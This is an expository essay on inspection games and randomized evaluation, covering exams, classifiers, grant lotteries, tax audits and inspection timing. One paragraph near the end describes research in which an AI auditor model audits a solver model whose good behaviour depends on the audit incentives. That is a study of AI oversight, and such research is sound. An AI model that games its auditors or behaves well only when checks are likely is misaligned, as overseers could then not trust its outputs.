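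The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the exam would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite him and a modern case in which *U.S. News* published the weights behind its law school ranking. Some schools responded by creating jobs for their own graduates and cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores.

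### Uncertain weights

Suppose a student has ten hours to study two topics, and the teacher wants the student to learn both. An hour of study adds 6 points to the score on the easier topic or 5 points to the score on the harder one. If each topic counts for half the grade, the student gets the highest grade, 30, by spending all ten hours on the easier topic. An even split would earn 27.5.

Suppose the teacher announces that a coin flip after the exam will decide which topic counts. Ten hours on the easier topic will earn either 60 or 0, while an even split will earn either 30 or 25. The averages are still 30 and 27.5, so a student who cares only about the average will ignore the harder topic. A risk-averse student will accept a slightly lower average to avoid the chance of a zero. For example, if the student values a grade at its square root, the best plan is about 5.5 hours on the easier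 topic and 4.5 on the harder one.

A teacher who knows which topic the student finds harder doesn't need the coin. Giving that topic 6/11 of the grade makes an hour of study on either topic equally valuable. But if half the class finds the other topic harder, the same weights push those students even further towards their easier topic.

Ederer and colleagues study this problem in a model of an employer and a worker. The worker privately knows which of two tasks is easier, and a unit of effort on the other task counts *λ* times as much towards the worker's total effort. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays a linear function of the two measures. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear pay schemes can induce both types of worker to put effort into both tasks. In the simplest random scheme, a coin flip decides which task earns *β* per unit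 of performance, and the other earns nothing. If the worker does both tasks, the difference in effort between them is

ln *λ* / (*rβ*)

where *r* measures the worker's risk aversion. The gap shrinks as the worker becomes more risk-averse, as the stakes rise, or as the tasks become more equal in difficulty. With *λ* = 1.25 and *β* = 9, a worker with *r* = 0.01 puts 3.2 units of effort into the easier task and 0.7 into the harder one. With *r* = 0.1 the figures are 1.9 and 1.7.

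The drawback is the risk, for which the employer has to compensate the worker with higher pay. A suitable published scheme is better for the employer than this kind of randomization if any of the following is true:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in measuring them are not perfectly correlated.
- The worker is not risk-averse enough for the coin flip to induce effort on both tasks.
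- The employer's desire for balanced effort is no stronger than the worker's preference for the easier task.

If the employer values balance enough, a well-designed random scheme beats every published linear one in three limiting cases: when the worker only very slightly prefers one task to the other, when the worker is extremely risk-averse and the measurements are very precise, and when the measurement errors are negligible or almost perfectly correlated. Numerical examples show that randomization can also do better well short of these limits.

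Exam boards and journals don't pay their submitters, so the submitters bear the risk themselves. The board or journal loses only if the risk drives good submitters away.

### Random verdicts that make faking pointless

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that randomness can also deter gaming by submitters who are indifferent to risk. In its simplest example, half the submitters are qualified and have a feature at level 2, and the rest are unqualified and have it at level 1. A submitter gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking level 2. If the evaluator accepts only level 2, every unqualified submitter fakes it, so no fixed rule can be right more than 50% of the time.

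Suppose the evaluator instead accepts everyone at level 2 and half of those at level 1. Faking now raises an unqualified submitter's chance of acceptance by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, so nobody gains from it. The evaluator is right about all the qualified submitters and half the others, so its accuracy is 75%.

The fixed rule fails in this example because there is no level 3 to require. When the pass mark can be raised, a fixed rule may be perfectly accurate but force qualified people to fake. Braverman and Garg therefore also consider "efficiency", which is accuracy minus the burden on qualified people of changing their features. They assume a single feature, where a higher value never means a less qualified person. Moving down adds no burden, and moving up in stages is never less of a burden than moving directly. Under these assumptions, some randomized rule that gives nobody a reason to change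 their feature achieves the highest possible efficiency.

In the earlier one-score example, acceptance was worth 100, each faked point cost 10, and the true standard was 70. An evaluator could raise the chance of acceptance steadily from 0% at a score of 65 to 100% at 75. Each extra point would then add 10 percentage points to the chance of acceptance, which is worth 10, the same as the cost of faking the point. If honest scores range evenly from 60 to 80, this rule is right 87.5% of the time and nobody fakes. A fixed pass mark of 80 is always right, but qualified people fake points to reach it, and the cost of doing so reduces the rule's efficiency to 75%.

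The evaluator must commit to the random rule, because once nobody has faked, a fixed cutoff at 70 would be perfectly accurate and the evaluator would be tempted to switch to it. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. Ederer and colleagues' scheme is more robust because it works even if the employer chooses the probabilities while the worker is working.

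One way to make the commitment credible is to restrict what the evaluator can see, so that its information is noisy. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation *σ*, an extra point raises the chance of passing by at most 0.4/*σ*. If faking a point takes effort worth a tenth of the value of acceptance, a standard deviation of about 4 points is enough to deter everyone from faking. It doesn't deter use of the 8-point surface feature in the running example, which takes almost no effort to add.

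Noise can also make verdicts fairer. Braverman and Garg give an example with two equally qualified groups, where faking is moderately harder for one than for the other. The most accurate fixed rule judged the smaller group less accurately, whether that group found faking harder or easier. Enough noise made the rule equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases it also raised overall accuracy.

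### When a mixture beats every fixed rule

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the analysis to items with many features. The evaluator publishes a set of rules and their probabilities, then makes a new draw from the set for each verdict. The best mixture can't be worse than the best fixed rule, because always using one rule counts as a mixture.

To state when it is strictly better, let *R*(*f*) be the error rate of rule *f* after submitters have responded to it, and let *R\** be the lowest such rate for any fixed rule the evaluator could use. A 50:50 mixture of rules *f* and *g* beats every fixed rule if and only if

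*R*(*f*) + *R*(*g*) − 2*R*(mixture) > [*R*(*f*) − *R\**] + [*R*(*g*) − *R\**]

The left side is the benefit of mixing, and the right side is how far the two rules fall short of the best one. This is only a rearrangement of *R*(mixture) < *R\**, so the more useful result explains where the benefit comes from. Suppose acceptance is worth 100:

- **Deterrence:** Satisfying either rule costs 60, and satisfying both costs 120. A submitter would pay 60 to pass a known rule, but not for a 50% chance.
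- **Dilution:** Satisfying one rule costs 40, but satisfying both costs 100 because they demand different things. The submitter satisfies one and gets in half the time instead of always.
- **Settling:** The submitter already passes one rule and would have to pay 60 to pass the other. The remaining 50% chance isn't worth the price.

If satisfying each rule costs 40 and satisfying both costs 80, the submitter satisfies both, and mixing has no effect. When no fixed rule is better than either of the two, mixing them is certain to help if unqualified submitters are at least as numerous as qualified ones in every group whose behaviour changes and outnumber them in at least one.

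Geary and Gouk tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about house prices, consumer credit and card fraud, with simulated gaming. Depending on how hard gaming was, the mixture was more accurate than the best fixed tree by up to 15, 8 and 13 percentage points respectively. It had no advantage when gaming was very easy or very hard, and adding more trees helped little. The simulation assumed that gaming was equally hard for all submitters and that the evaluator knew how hard it was.

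They also tested secrecy on the fraud data, where a hidden fixed tree at first did as well as the published mixture or better. But when submitters shared their verdicts, the hidden tree's advantage disappeared within 100 observations, even though 5% of the reports were false. The mixture kept its advantage because there was no single rule to discover.

### What a second attempt does

Drawing a new rule for every verdict prevents submitters from learning which one will apply, but it also gives them a reason to try again. In Braverman and Garg's two-level example, an unqualified submitter has a 50% chance on each attempt. If attempts are free, the results are:

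| Attempts allowed | Unqualified submitters accepted | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

A fixed rule achieves 50%, so each additional attempt halves the remaining benefit. Deterrence can disappear sooner. The submitter who wouldn't pay 60 for one 50% chance will pay it for two, because two attempts give the changed item a 75% chance of getting in.

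As with noise, the evaluator can draw once for each item and reuse the result, which keeps an unqualified item's chance at 50%. To do this, it must either keep a record of past items or recalculate the draw from the item and a secret key. With recalculation, a reworded item may get a new draw, which was the flaw in Diffix's sticky noise.

Alternatively, the evaluator can draw one rule per period and apply it to everyone, as an exam board does when it sets one secret paper for all candidates. The evaluator doesn't need to remember items or submitters. However, early verdicts may reveal the rule, so the evaluator should hold back all results until submissions close. Submitters can also return next period. If each period of waiting cuts the value of acceptance by 30%, a submitter who spends 60 to satisfy one of the two rules and then tries every period until accepted can expect a return of about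 77, so gaming is still profitable. To deter it, each wait would have to cut the value by more than two thirds.

Allowing only one attempt preserves the full benefit, but the evaluator must remember who or what it has already judged.

| Repair | Memory needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One stored draw per item | A record of items, unless the draw can be recalculated | Edited items may get a new draw |
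| One draw per period for everyone | None | Submitters may learn the rule or wait for the next one |
| One attempt | A record of items or submitters | Good items can fail permanently through bad luck |

Storing the random draw makes an unlucky result permanent, as storing noise does, and so does allowing only one attempt. Under the rule that accepts scores between 65 and 75 with a probability that rises with the score, a qualified person with a score of 71 has a 40% chance of rejection.

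### Is it fair?

One objection to random verdicts is that two identical applicants can get different results. Braverman and Garg note that the law sometimes forbids this, including for college admissions in some jurisdictions. Geary and Gouk reply that a fixed rule also harms people, because either it is easy to game or its pass mark is so high that it rejects some qualified people, often those least able to game it. Drawing the rule at random only once per period partly answers the objection, since identical applicants in the same period get the same verdict.

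If the criteria are secret, applicants can't tell what to improve, and anyone with inside information has an advantage. Braverman and Garg add that some information is bound to leak. Publishing the possible rules and their probabilities avoids most of these problems, since applicants then know everything except the outcome of the draw. They still have to trust that the draw isn't rigged, and Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

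### Research grants by lottery

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its Fellows decide which applications are good enough to fund, and a random draw then picks the winners from those. Applicants therefore gain nothing by polishing a proposal that is already safely above the threshold. The Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grants Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) presents this as a benefit, since applicants and university research offices no longer need to edit an application repeatedly.

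The lottery also attracted more applicants. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), their number rose by about 70%, and around 60% passed the threshold in each round. The assessors' total workload has grown unless each application now takes at least 41% less time to assess.

The Academy also hoped to reduce bias:

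| Group | Applications before | Awards before | Applications after | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British researchers | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Both groups won a larger share of the awards, mainly because they made up a larger share of the applicants. Their share of awards was still one or two percentage points below their share of applications. The lottery seems to have had more effect on who applied than on applicants' relative chances, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

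Applicants may find it easier to accept losing a lottery than losing a contest. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports the Academy's head as saying that rejected applicants have become more accepting of the outcome. The Academy can now also tell them whether they failed on a particular criterion or were just unlucky.

It has commissioned two outside academics, Philip Clarke and Adrian Barnett, to study the scheme, which will continue until 2028. Because chance decides which of the qualified applicants get money, the two academics can compare winners with losers to measure how a grant affects a researcher's career.

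The rules limit how often an applicant can enter the draw. Researchers may submit one application per round. They may resubmit an unsuccessful one only once and must declare the resubmission. A proposal that lost only in the draw may be resubmitted unchanged, but it has to pass the threshold again. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. If 60% of applications passed the threshold, as in earlier rounds, each had about a 32% chance in the draw. A proposal certain to pass the threshold would then have about a 53% chance of a grant over the two permitted rounds, compared with 85% if it could enter five.

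## Random checks when not everything can be inspected

The British Academy's lottery applies chance to the verdict itself. Ticket inspectors and tax auditors, who can't examine every case, often use chance to decide which ones to examine. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that an inspection game differs from quality control, where faults are accidental, because the other side plans its violations around the inspections.

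In most inspection games, the inspector chooses whom to check at random, and a check always reveals the truth. The end of this section considers checks that can give wrong results.

### The basic game

The evaluator here is an inspector, and the submitter decides whether to follow a rule. A violation gains the submitter 1 if the inspector misses it, and loses the submitter 4 if the inspector catches it. Each check costs the inspector 1. A missed violation costs the inspector 5, and a caught one costs nothing beyond the check. The table gives the inspector's payoff first and the submitter's second:

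| | Submitter complies | Submitter violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Inspector doesn't check | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |

Neither player can afford to be predictable. If the inspector always checked, the submitter would always comply, and the checks would be a waste of money. If the inspector then stopped checking, the submitter would start violating, and checks would be worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each player's probability leaving the other indifferent:

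1. If the inspector checks with probability *p*, a violation brings the submitter (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p* on average. Complying brings 0, so the two are equal when *p* = 1/5.
2. If the submitter violates with probability *q*, skipping the check costs the inspector 5*q* on average. A check costs 1, so the two are equal when *q* = 1/5.

The inspector therefore checks a fifth of the time, and the submitter violates the rules equally often. The inspector's average loss is 1, with 0.2 from the checks and 0.8 from missed violations, which occur in 16% of cases and add a loss of 5 each.

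### Why a larger fine may not reduce violations

Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. This has an odd consequence:

| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Submitter loses 9 instead of 4 when caught | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| A check costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| A missed violation costs the inspector 10 instead of 5 | 20% | 10% | 1 |

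A larger fine deters violations at first. The inspector then finds fewer of them and cuts back on checks, until violating is as attractive as before. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) applied this reasoning to criminals and the police. It contradicted the standard economic view, dating back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, that severe penalties can replace frequent checks. If Tsebelis is right, a legislature that wants less crime should make policing cheaper or reward the police for catching criminals.

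The result depends on the inspector not gaining from the fine. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves both shares. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the operator checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers dodge the fare.

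In this equilibrium, fines should also exactly cover the cost of checking, but in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus notes that the city's figures roughly matched the formula for the inspection rate. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the checks weren't purely random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors and got away in time.

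In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) raise two broader objections. The result fails if the policymaker moves first, a case covered below. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the choices are discrete, such as violating or not, and the change in payoffs is small enough. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replies with two more complicated models in which penalties still affect only the police.

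Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, partly reconciles the two sides. Suppose a factory is supposed to spend 10 on pollution control but could spend 6 or nothing. An inspection costs the agency 2. Catching the factory is worth 4 to the agency if the factory spent 6, and 10 if it spent nothing. Franckx's formulas then give these results:

| Fine for spending 6 | Fine for spending nothing | Inspection rate | Factory's behaviour |
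|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 25% | Spends 10 (80% of the time) or nothing (20%) |
| 20 | 45 | 22% | Spends 10 (80%) or nothing (20%) |
| 20 | 100 | 20% | Spends 10 (50%) or 6 (50%) |

The small increase in the fine changes only the inspection rate, as Tsebelis predicted. The large increase ends the worst violations but makes milder ones more common. Average spending stays at 8 throughout because, in this example, the value of a catch equals the shortfall in spending.

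Laboratory evidence is less favourable to Tsebelis. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play 30 rounds of a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. The theory predicted that the larger fine would reduce the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. In practice it reduced both, and affected theft more strongly than inspection. Inspectors checked too rarely when the fine was small and too often when it was large. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't reason as far ahead as the theory assumes.

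Fines can also matter if people copy whoever is doing better. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models this behaviour and finds that crime and inspection rates circle around the equilibrium without settling there. In a finite population, a chance swing eventually eliminates either crime or law-abiding behaviour. Crime is more likely to disappear when fines are large or barely above the gain from crime than when they are in between. The elimination is permanent only because the model's citizens never try anything they haven't seen someone else do.

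### Announcing the inspection rate

Suppose the inspector in the basic game can commit to a policy. The inspector announces that a random device will select 21% of cases for checking, and submitters believe it. A violation now has an average payoff of 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05, so submitters comply. The inspector's cost falls from 1 to 0.21, and the inspector can bring it arbitrarily close to 0.2.

The inspection rate hardly changes, but the inspector saves money because there are no more missed violations, which accounted for 0.8 of the original cost. Commitment also restores the effect of the fine. If a caught submitter loses 9 instead of 4, an inspection rate just above 10% is enough to deter violations, and the inspector's cost falls to about 0.1.

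The inspector will still be tempted to break the promise and stop checking once everyone complies. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, notes that outsiders find it extremely difficult to tell whether an auditor is following a random policy. If an inspector checks nobody this week, the random draws may simply have selected nobody.

One solution is to put somebody else in charge of the checks. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that hands audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals can do as well as one that can commit fully. The government couldn't achieve this by committing to the same totals while keeping control of the audits. A manager with suitable incentives will keep auditing after the government would prefer to stop.

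Submitters also have to know the inspection rate, because they respond to what they believe it is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) makes this point about audits of people who game a scoring rule. If the true rate is 21% but submitters think it is 15%, they expect to gain 0.25 on average from a violation, and the inspector carries out checks that don't deter anyone.

People seem to be bad at working out the inspection rate for themselves. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an experiment with 675 participants, some of whom could take money intended for the German Red Cross. These potential takers knew the fine but not the chance of detection, which another participant chose. When a person had set the fine, larger fines went with higher chances of detection. But the potential takers' average guess about detection was nearly the same for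 every fine. The experiment doesn't directly test Tsebelis's game, because detection was costly to the enforcers while the benefit went to the charity. It does suggest that an inspector who wants credit for frequent checks should publish how frequent they are.

### A few inspections over many periods

An inspector often has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Work on such problems began in the 1960s with studies of how to enforce a ban on nuclear tests (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, *Inspection games in arms control*, 1996). In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher solved a basic version, in which the submitter wants to violate once and can count the inspections as they happen.

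Let *v*(*n*, *m*) be the value of the game to the inspector when *n* periods and *m* inspections remain. Full compliance is worth 0 to the inspector, a missed violation is worth −1, and a caught one is worth *b*, the penalty factor. The submitter's payoff is always the opposite of the inspector's. In each period, the two players face this game:

| | Submitter complies for now | Submitter violates |
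|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | *v*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | *b* |
| Inspector waits | *v*(*n* − 1, *m*) | −1 |

If the inspector has enough inspections for every remaining period, the submitter complies and the value is 0. If none are left, the submitter violates safely and the value is −1. All other values follow by working backwards. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty factor of 1, the steps are:

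1. **One period left.** An inspector who still has the inspection uses it for certain. The submitter complies, and the value is 0.
2. **Two periods left.** If the inspector inspects with probability *p*, the value is −*p* when the submitter complies for now, and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when the submitter violates. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3.
3. **Three periods left.** Compliance for now gives −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3, and a violation again gives 2*p* − 1. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, which gives a value of −1/2.

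The inspector therefore inspects with probability 1/4 in the first period. If the inspection is still unused, the probability is 1/3 in the second period and 1 in the third. Before the game starts, the chances that the inspection will happen in the first, second and third periods are therefore 25%, 25% and 50%. The last period is the most likely because an unused inspection remains a deterrent, and once it is used, every later period is unguarded.

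The submitter can't average more than 1/2 against this plan. Violating immediately succeeds three quarters of the time and fails otherwise, for an average payoff of 1/2. Waiting for the inspection to pass and then violating succeeds half the time, and otherwise the submitter complies in the last period, so the average is also 1/2. If the submitter knew the date in advance, a violation in another period would always succeed, and the inspector's payoff would be −1. Keeping the date unpredictable halves that loss. In other settings fixed dates work better, as the next section explains.

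A general formula appears in work by von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. For a single intended violation it is

*v*(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / *s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *m*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. Over ten periods with a penalty factor of 1, one inspection gives a value of −0.82, three give −0.48 and five give −0.20. Inspecting five periods at random removes about four fifths of the loss, but inspecting any nine removes none of it if the dates are known.

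A larger penalty factor makes the inspector wait longer. With one inspection, three periods and *b* = 4, the probability of inspecting in the first period falls from 1/4 to 1/7, and the value improves from −1/2 to −2/7. If *b* = 0, the inspector stops the violation but imposes no further penalty, and every possible set of inspection dates should be equally likely.

Von Stengel shows that the best inspection probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on whether the submitter has already got away with a violation. This holds even if the submitter plans several violations that bring different rewards. If the submitter in the three-period example wants to violate twice, the value to the inspector falls to −3/4, but the probabilities are still 1/4, 1/3 and 1. This is convenient because an inspector who didn't check a period normally doesn't know what happened in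 it.

The reason is easiest to see when the submitter intends only one violation. Once that violation has gone unnoticed, nothing the inspector does makes any difference, so the inspector can safely act as if it were still to come. With several violations, the result holds only if the penalty for each is proportional to the reward it would have brought and the game ends when the inspector catches one. The result applies only to undetected violations. A later section covers audit rates that depend on past findings, which are a different defence.

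Commitment helps here as well. In 1966 Michael Maschler studied an inspector who lets a "roulette wheel" with known odds decide in each period whether to inspect. He assumed that a violation is bad for the inspector even when caught, because deterrence has failed. Von Stengel extends this analysis to several violations and finds that the committed inspector uses the same probabilities as without commitment, but the submitter now complies as long as any inspections remain. If a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, commitment reduces the expected loss in the three-period example from 0.8 to 0.5. The remaining loss arises because, in half of all cases, the inspector uses the inspection before the last period and the submitter then violates safely.

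### Auditing tax returns

In tax and insurance, the evaluator has to pay to verify what the submitter reports. Taxpayers have no reason to overstate their income, so a tax office only needs to audit reports of low income. Economists have shown that auditing these reports at random can achieve the same honesty as auditing all of them, for less money.

Suppose people with low incomes owe 10 and people with high incomes owe 40. Anyone caught underreporting pays the full 40 plus a fine of 60, the most the law allows. If the tax office commits to auditing a random third of low reports, a high earner who underreports has a two-thirds chance of paying 10 and a one-third chance of paying 100. That averages 40, the same as the tax on an honest report, so cheating no longer pays.

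Rewarding honest people can further reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose the office charges 20 on every low report and pays 40 to anyone whose audit confirms it. If it audits a quarter of low reports, an honest low earner still pays 20 − 40/4 = 10 on average. A cheat pays 20 three quarters of the time and 100 one quarter of the time, which again averages 40. The office can audit a quarter of low reports instead of a third because cheats pay the higher charge but never receive the reward. Under very general conditions, the best policy for an evaluator that can commit to one includes both random audits and rewards for confirmed honesty. In this example, however, three quarters of honest low earners pay twice what they should.

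Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, analyze the case where the tax office can't commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose the charges are still 10 and 40, half of all taxpayers have high incomes, and an audit costs 10. Each audit of a cheat brings in 90, so audits are worthwhile only if at least one low report in nine is false. In equilibrium, the office still audits a third of low reports, but now an eighth of high earners cheat. Because the office collects the fines, raising the fine from 60 to 120 does reduce cheating, to one high earner in 14.

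A limited audit budget can make cheating much more common. Suppose the tax office can afford to audit only 18% of taxpayers. If everyone were honest, half would report low incomes, and the budget would cover 36% of those reports, enough to deter cheating. But the office won't start auditing until one low report in nine is false. By then 56% of taxpayers report low incomes, the budget covers only 32% of their reports, and cheating pays. Each additional cheat lowers the others' risk of an audit, so cheating spreads until every high earner underreports.

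Graetz and colleagues call this a congestion effect, and find that a binding budget generally leads to total noncompliance. The result is extreme because everyone in the model cheats whenever it pays, while many real taxpayers are honest regardless. But the US Internal Revenue Service did face budget limits. In 1979 it identified 9.4 million cases of underreporting by matching records but investigated only 3.6 million, even though investigations brought in an average of ten dollars for every dollar spent.

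### When checks make mistakes

A check can miss a violation or wrongly flag someone who complied. Missed violations are the simpler problem. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a general solution in which both the inspection rate and the violation rate are inversely proportional to the chance that a check detects a violation. If that chance is 80% in the basic game, both rates rise from 20% to 25%. If the chance is below 20%, even constant checking won't deter anyone.

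False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish people who comply too. Suppose checks catch every violation but also flag 10% of compliant submitters, who lose the same 4. The expected payoff from complying is now −0.4*p* instead of 0, while the expected payoff from a violation is still 1 − 5*p*. The inspection rate needed to deter violations rises from 20% to 21.7%, and to 27.8% if checks also miss a fifth of violations. If a check flagged half of all submitters regardless of what they did, no inspection rate would be high enough.

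False alarms also affect the inspector's incentives, as Avenhaus shows with a model of arms control. Suppose checks are free and catch every violation. Without false alarms, the inspector could check everyone and nobody would violate. But if a false alarm harms the inspector, for example by leading to an embarrassing investigation, an inspector who expects full compliance would rather not check at all, so certain compliance is no longer an equilibrium. With a false alarm rate of 10% and a loss to the inspector of 2 per false alarm, submitters in the basic game would violate 3.8% of the time, even with free checks.

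Avenhaus's solution again has the inspector commit to a strategy. The inspector always checks but can choose how strict the test is. A stricter test catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The inspector announces the least strict test that still makes compliance worthwhile, and the inspected state complies, though false alarms still occur.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply a similar game to two AI models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides which answers to challenge. In their equilibrium, the solver's rate of good behaviour is

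(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false positive)

With a reward of 5, an audit cost of 1 and no cost for false positives, this is 80%, as in the basic game. A false-positive cost of 1 reduces it to 67%, because the auditor becomes more reluctant to challenge answers. Larger penalties for the solver again reduce auditing. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the equilibrium isn't stable when both models learn gradually, so they added a program that adjusts the rewards throughout training. In tests with a small language model, this reduced confidently wrong answers to programming problems by up to 52%.

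*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that an inspector who loses nothing from false alarms will favour ever rarer audits with ever larger penalties, which deter just as well and cost less. In the basic game with 10% false alarms, a penalty of 999 would let the inspector check only about one case in 900. An honest submitter would then have roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of losing 999 despite doing nothing wrong. Capping the penalty prevents this, but the inspector has to pay for more checks.

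## Predictable or surprise inspections

In Dresher's three-period game, an inspector who kept the date of the only inspection secret lost half as much as one whose date was known. But secrecy spreads the threat of inspection over many dates or places, and the chance of inspection at any one of them may be too low to change anyone's behaviour. Fixed dates can also be better when an inspector wants to learn as much as possible from each visit, or to show the other side that visits still happen.

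### Announcing what the test will cover

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to police patrols. Drivers who don't know where the patrols are slow down everywhere if the risk of a fine is high enough, and nowhere if it isn't.

Suppose a course has ten topics, but the exam can cover only two. A correct answer is worth 30 to a student. Learning a topic takes effort worth 10 to a struggling student and 4 to a strong one. The teacher can keep the two topics secret, announce them, or name five topics and later draw two of those at random.

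| The teacher announces | Chance that a possible topic comes up | Expected reward for learning it | Topics the struggling student learns | Topics the strong student learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| A shortlist of five | 40% | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| The exact two | 100% | 30 | 2 | 2 |

Announcing the exact topics leads both students to ignore most of the course, which is the usual complaint about teaching to the test. But the struggling student learns two topics instead of none. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be more concentrated for people who find effort harder, which for struggling learners means announcing exactly what the test requires.

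Secrecy works better when rewards are larger or checks are more frequent. If a correct answer were worth 60, the expected reward for learning each topic would be 12 even with a secret exam, and the struggling student would learn all ten.

The shortlist makes the struggling student study more than either extreme does, because it spreads the threat of being tested almost as widely as it can without making it too weak to work. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) explains police crackdowns similarly. Police who can't deter speeding everywhere may do best to watch some times and places intensively and leave the rest alone. Traffic data from the Belgian police supported several implications of the theory.

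The advantage of concentrating checks in this example depends on the all-or-nothing response, where a risk below the threshold has no effect. If even a small risk produced some effort, spreading the checks could be better.

### Projects that end in success or failure

Lazear's patrols catch only what a driver is doing at the time, but some inspections also uncover past conduct. For those inspections, the best timing depends on whether honest work shortens or lengthens a project.

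Suppose a funder pays a researcher a salary of 1 a year until a project ends. If the researcher works, a breakthrough arrives at a rate of 0.4 a year, or after two and a half years on average, and ends the project. A researcher who shirks never makes the breakthrough and, without inspections, could be paid indefinitely. Each inspection reveals any past shirking, and the funder ends the project if there was any. Both sides discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year.

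Honest work is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 2 to the researcher, while shirking without inspections is worth 1/0.1 = 10. The funder can make shirking worth only 2 in two ways:

- **Fixed dates:** The funder inspects every 2.23 years. A shirker collects the salary until the first inspection, which is worth (1 − e^(−0.1 × 2.23))/0.1 = 2.
- **Random dates:** The funder inspects at a constant rate of 0.4 a year, however long ago the last inspection was. The shirker's salary is then worth 1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 2.

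With fixed dates, 59% of honest researchers finish before the first inspection, and the funder carries out an average of 0.69 inspections per project, compared with 1 for random dates. Fixed dates require the fewest inspections on average of all possible policies here.

The shirker in this example is patient, and the shirker's project will last until the funder ends it, so losing the salary in two years hurts almost as much as losing it now. A late inspection is therefore still a strong deterrent, and the funder often avoids paying for it because the honest researcher has already finished. Random dates would make some inspections earlier, when most honest projects are still running.

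The opposite is true of maintenance. Suppose a technician's job is to prevent breakdowns. The job is worth 1 a year to a technician who works and 6 to one who shirks, but shirking causes breakdowns at a rate of 0.4 a year, and a breakdown ends the job. Working is worth 1/0.1 = 10, and shirking without inspections is worth 6/(0.1 + 0.4) = 12. Fixed inspections deter shirking only if they come at least every 3.58 years. Random inspections need to come only once every ten years on average, since shirking is then worth 6/(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 10.

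A technician who shirks has a 76% chance of causing a breakdown within 3.58 years, so they have little to fear from an inspection that far away. With random dates, an inspection could always come next week. The inspection rate has to stay constant, because a technician who knew the risk had passed could start shirking safely.

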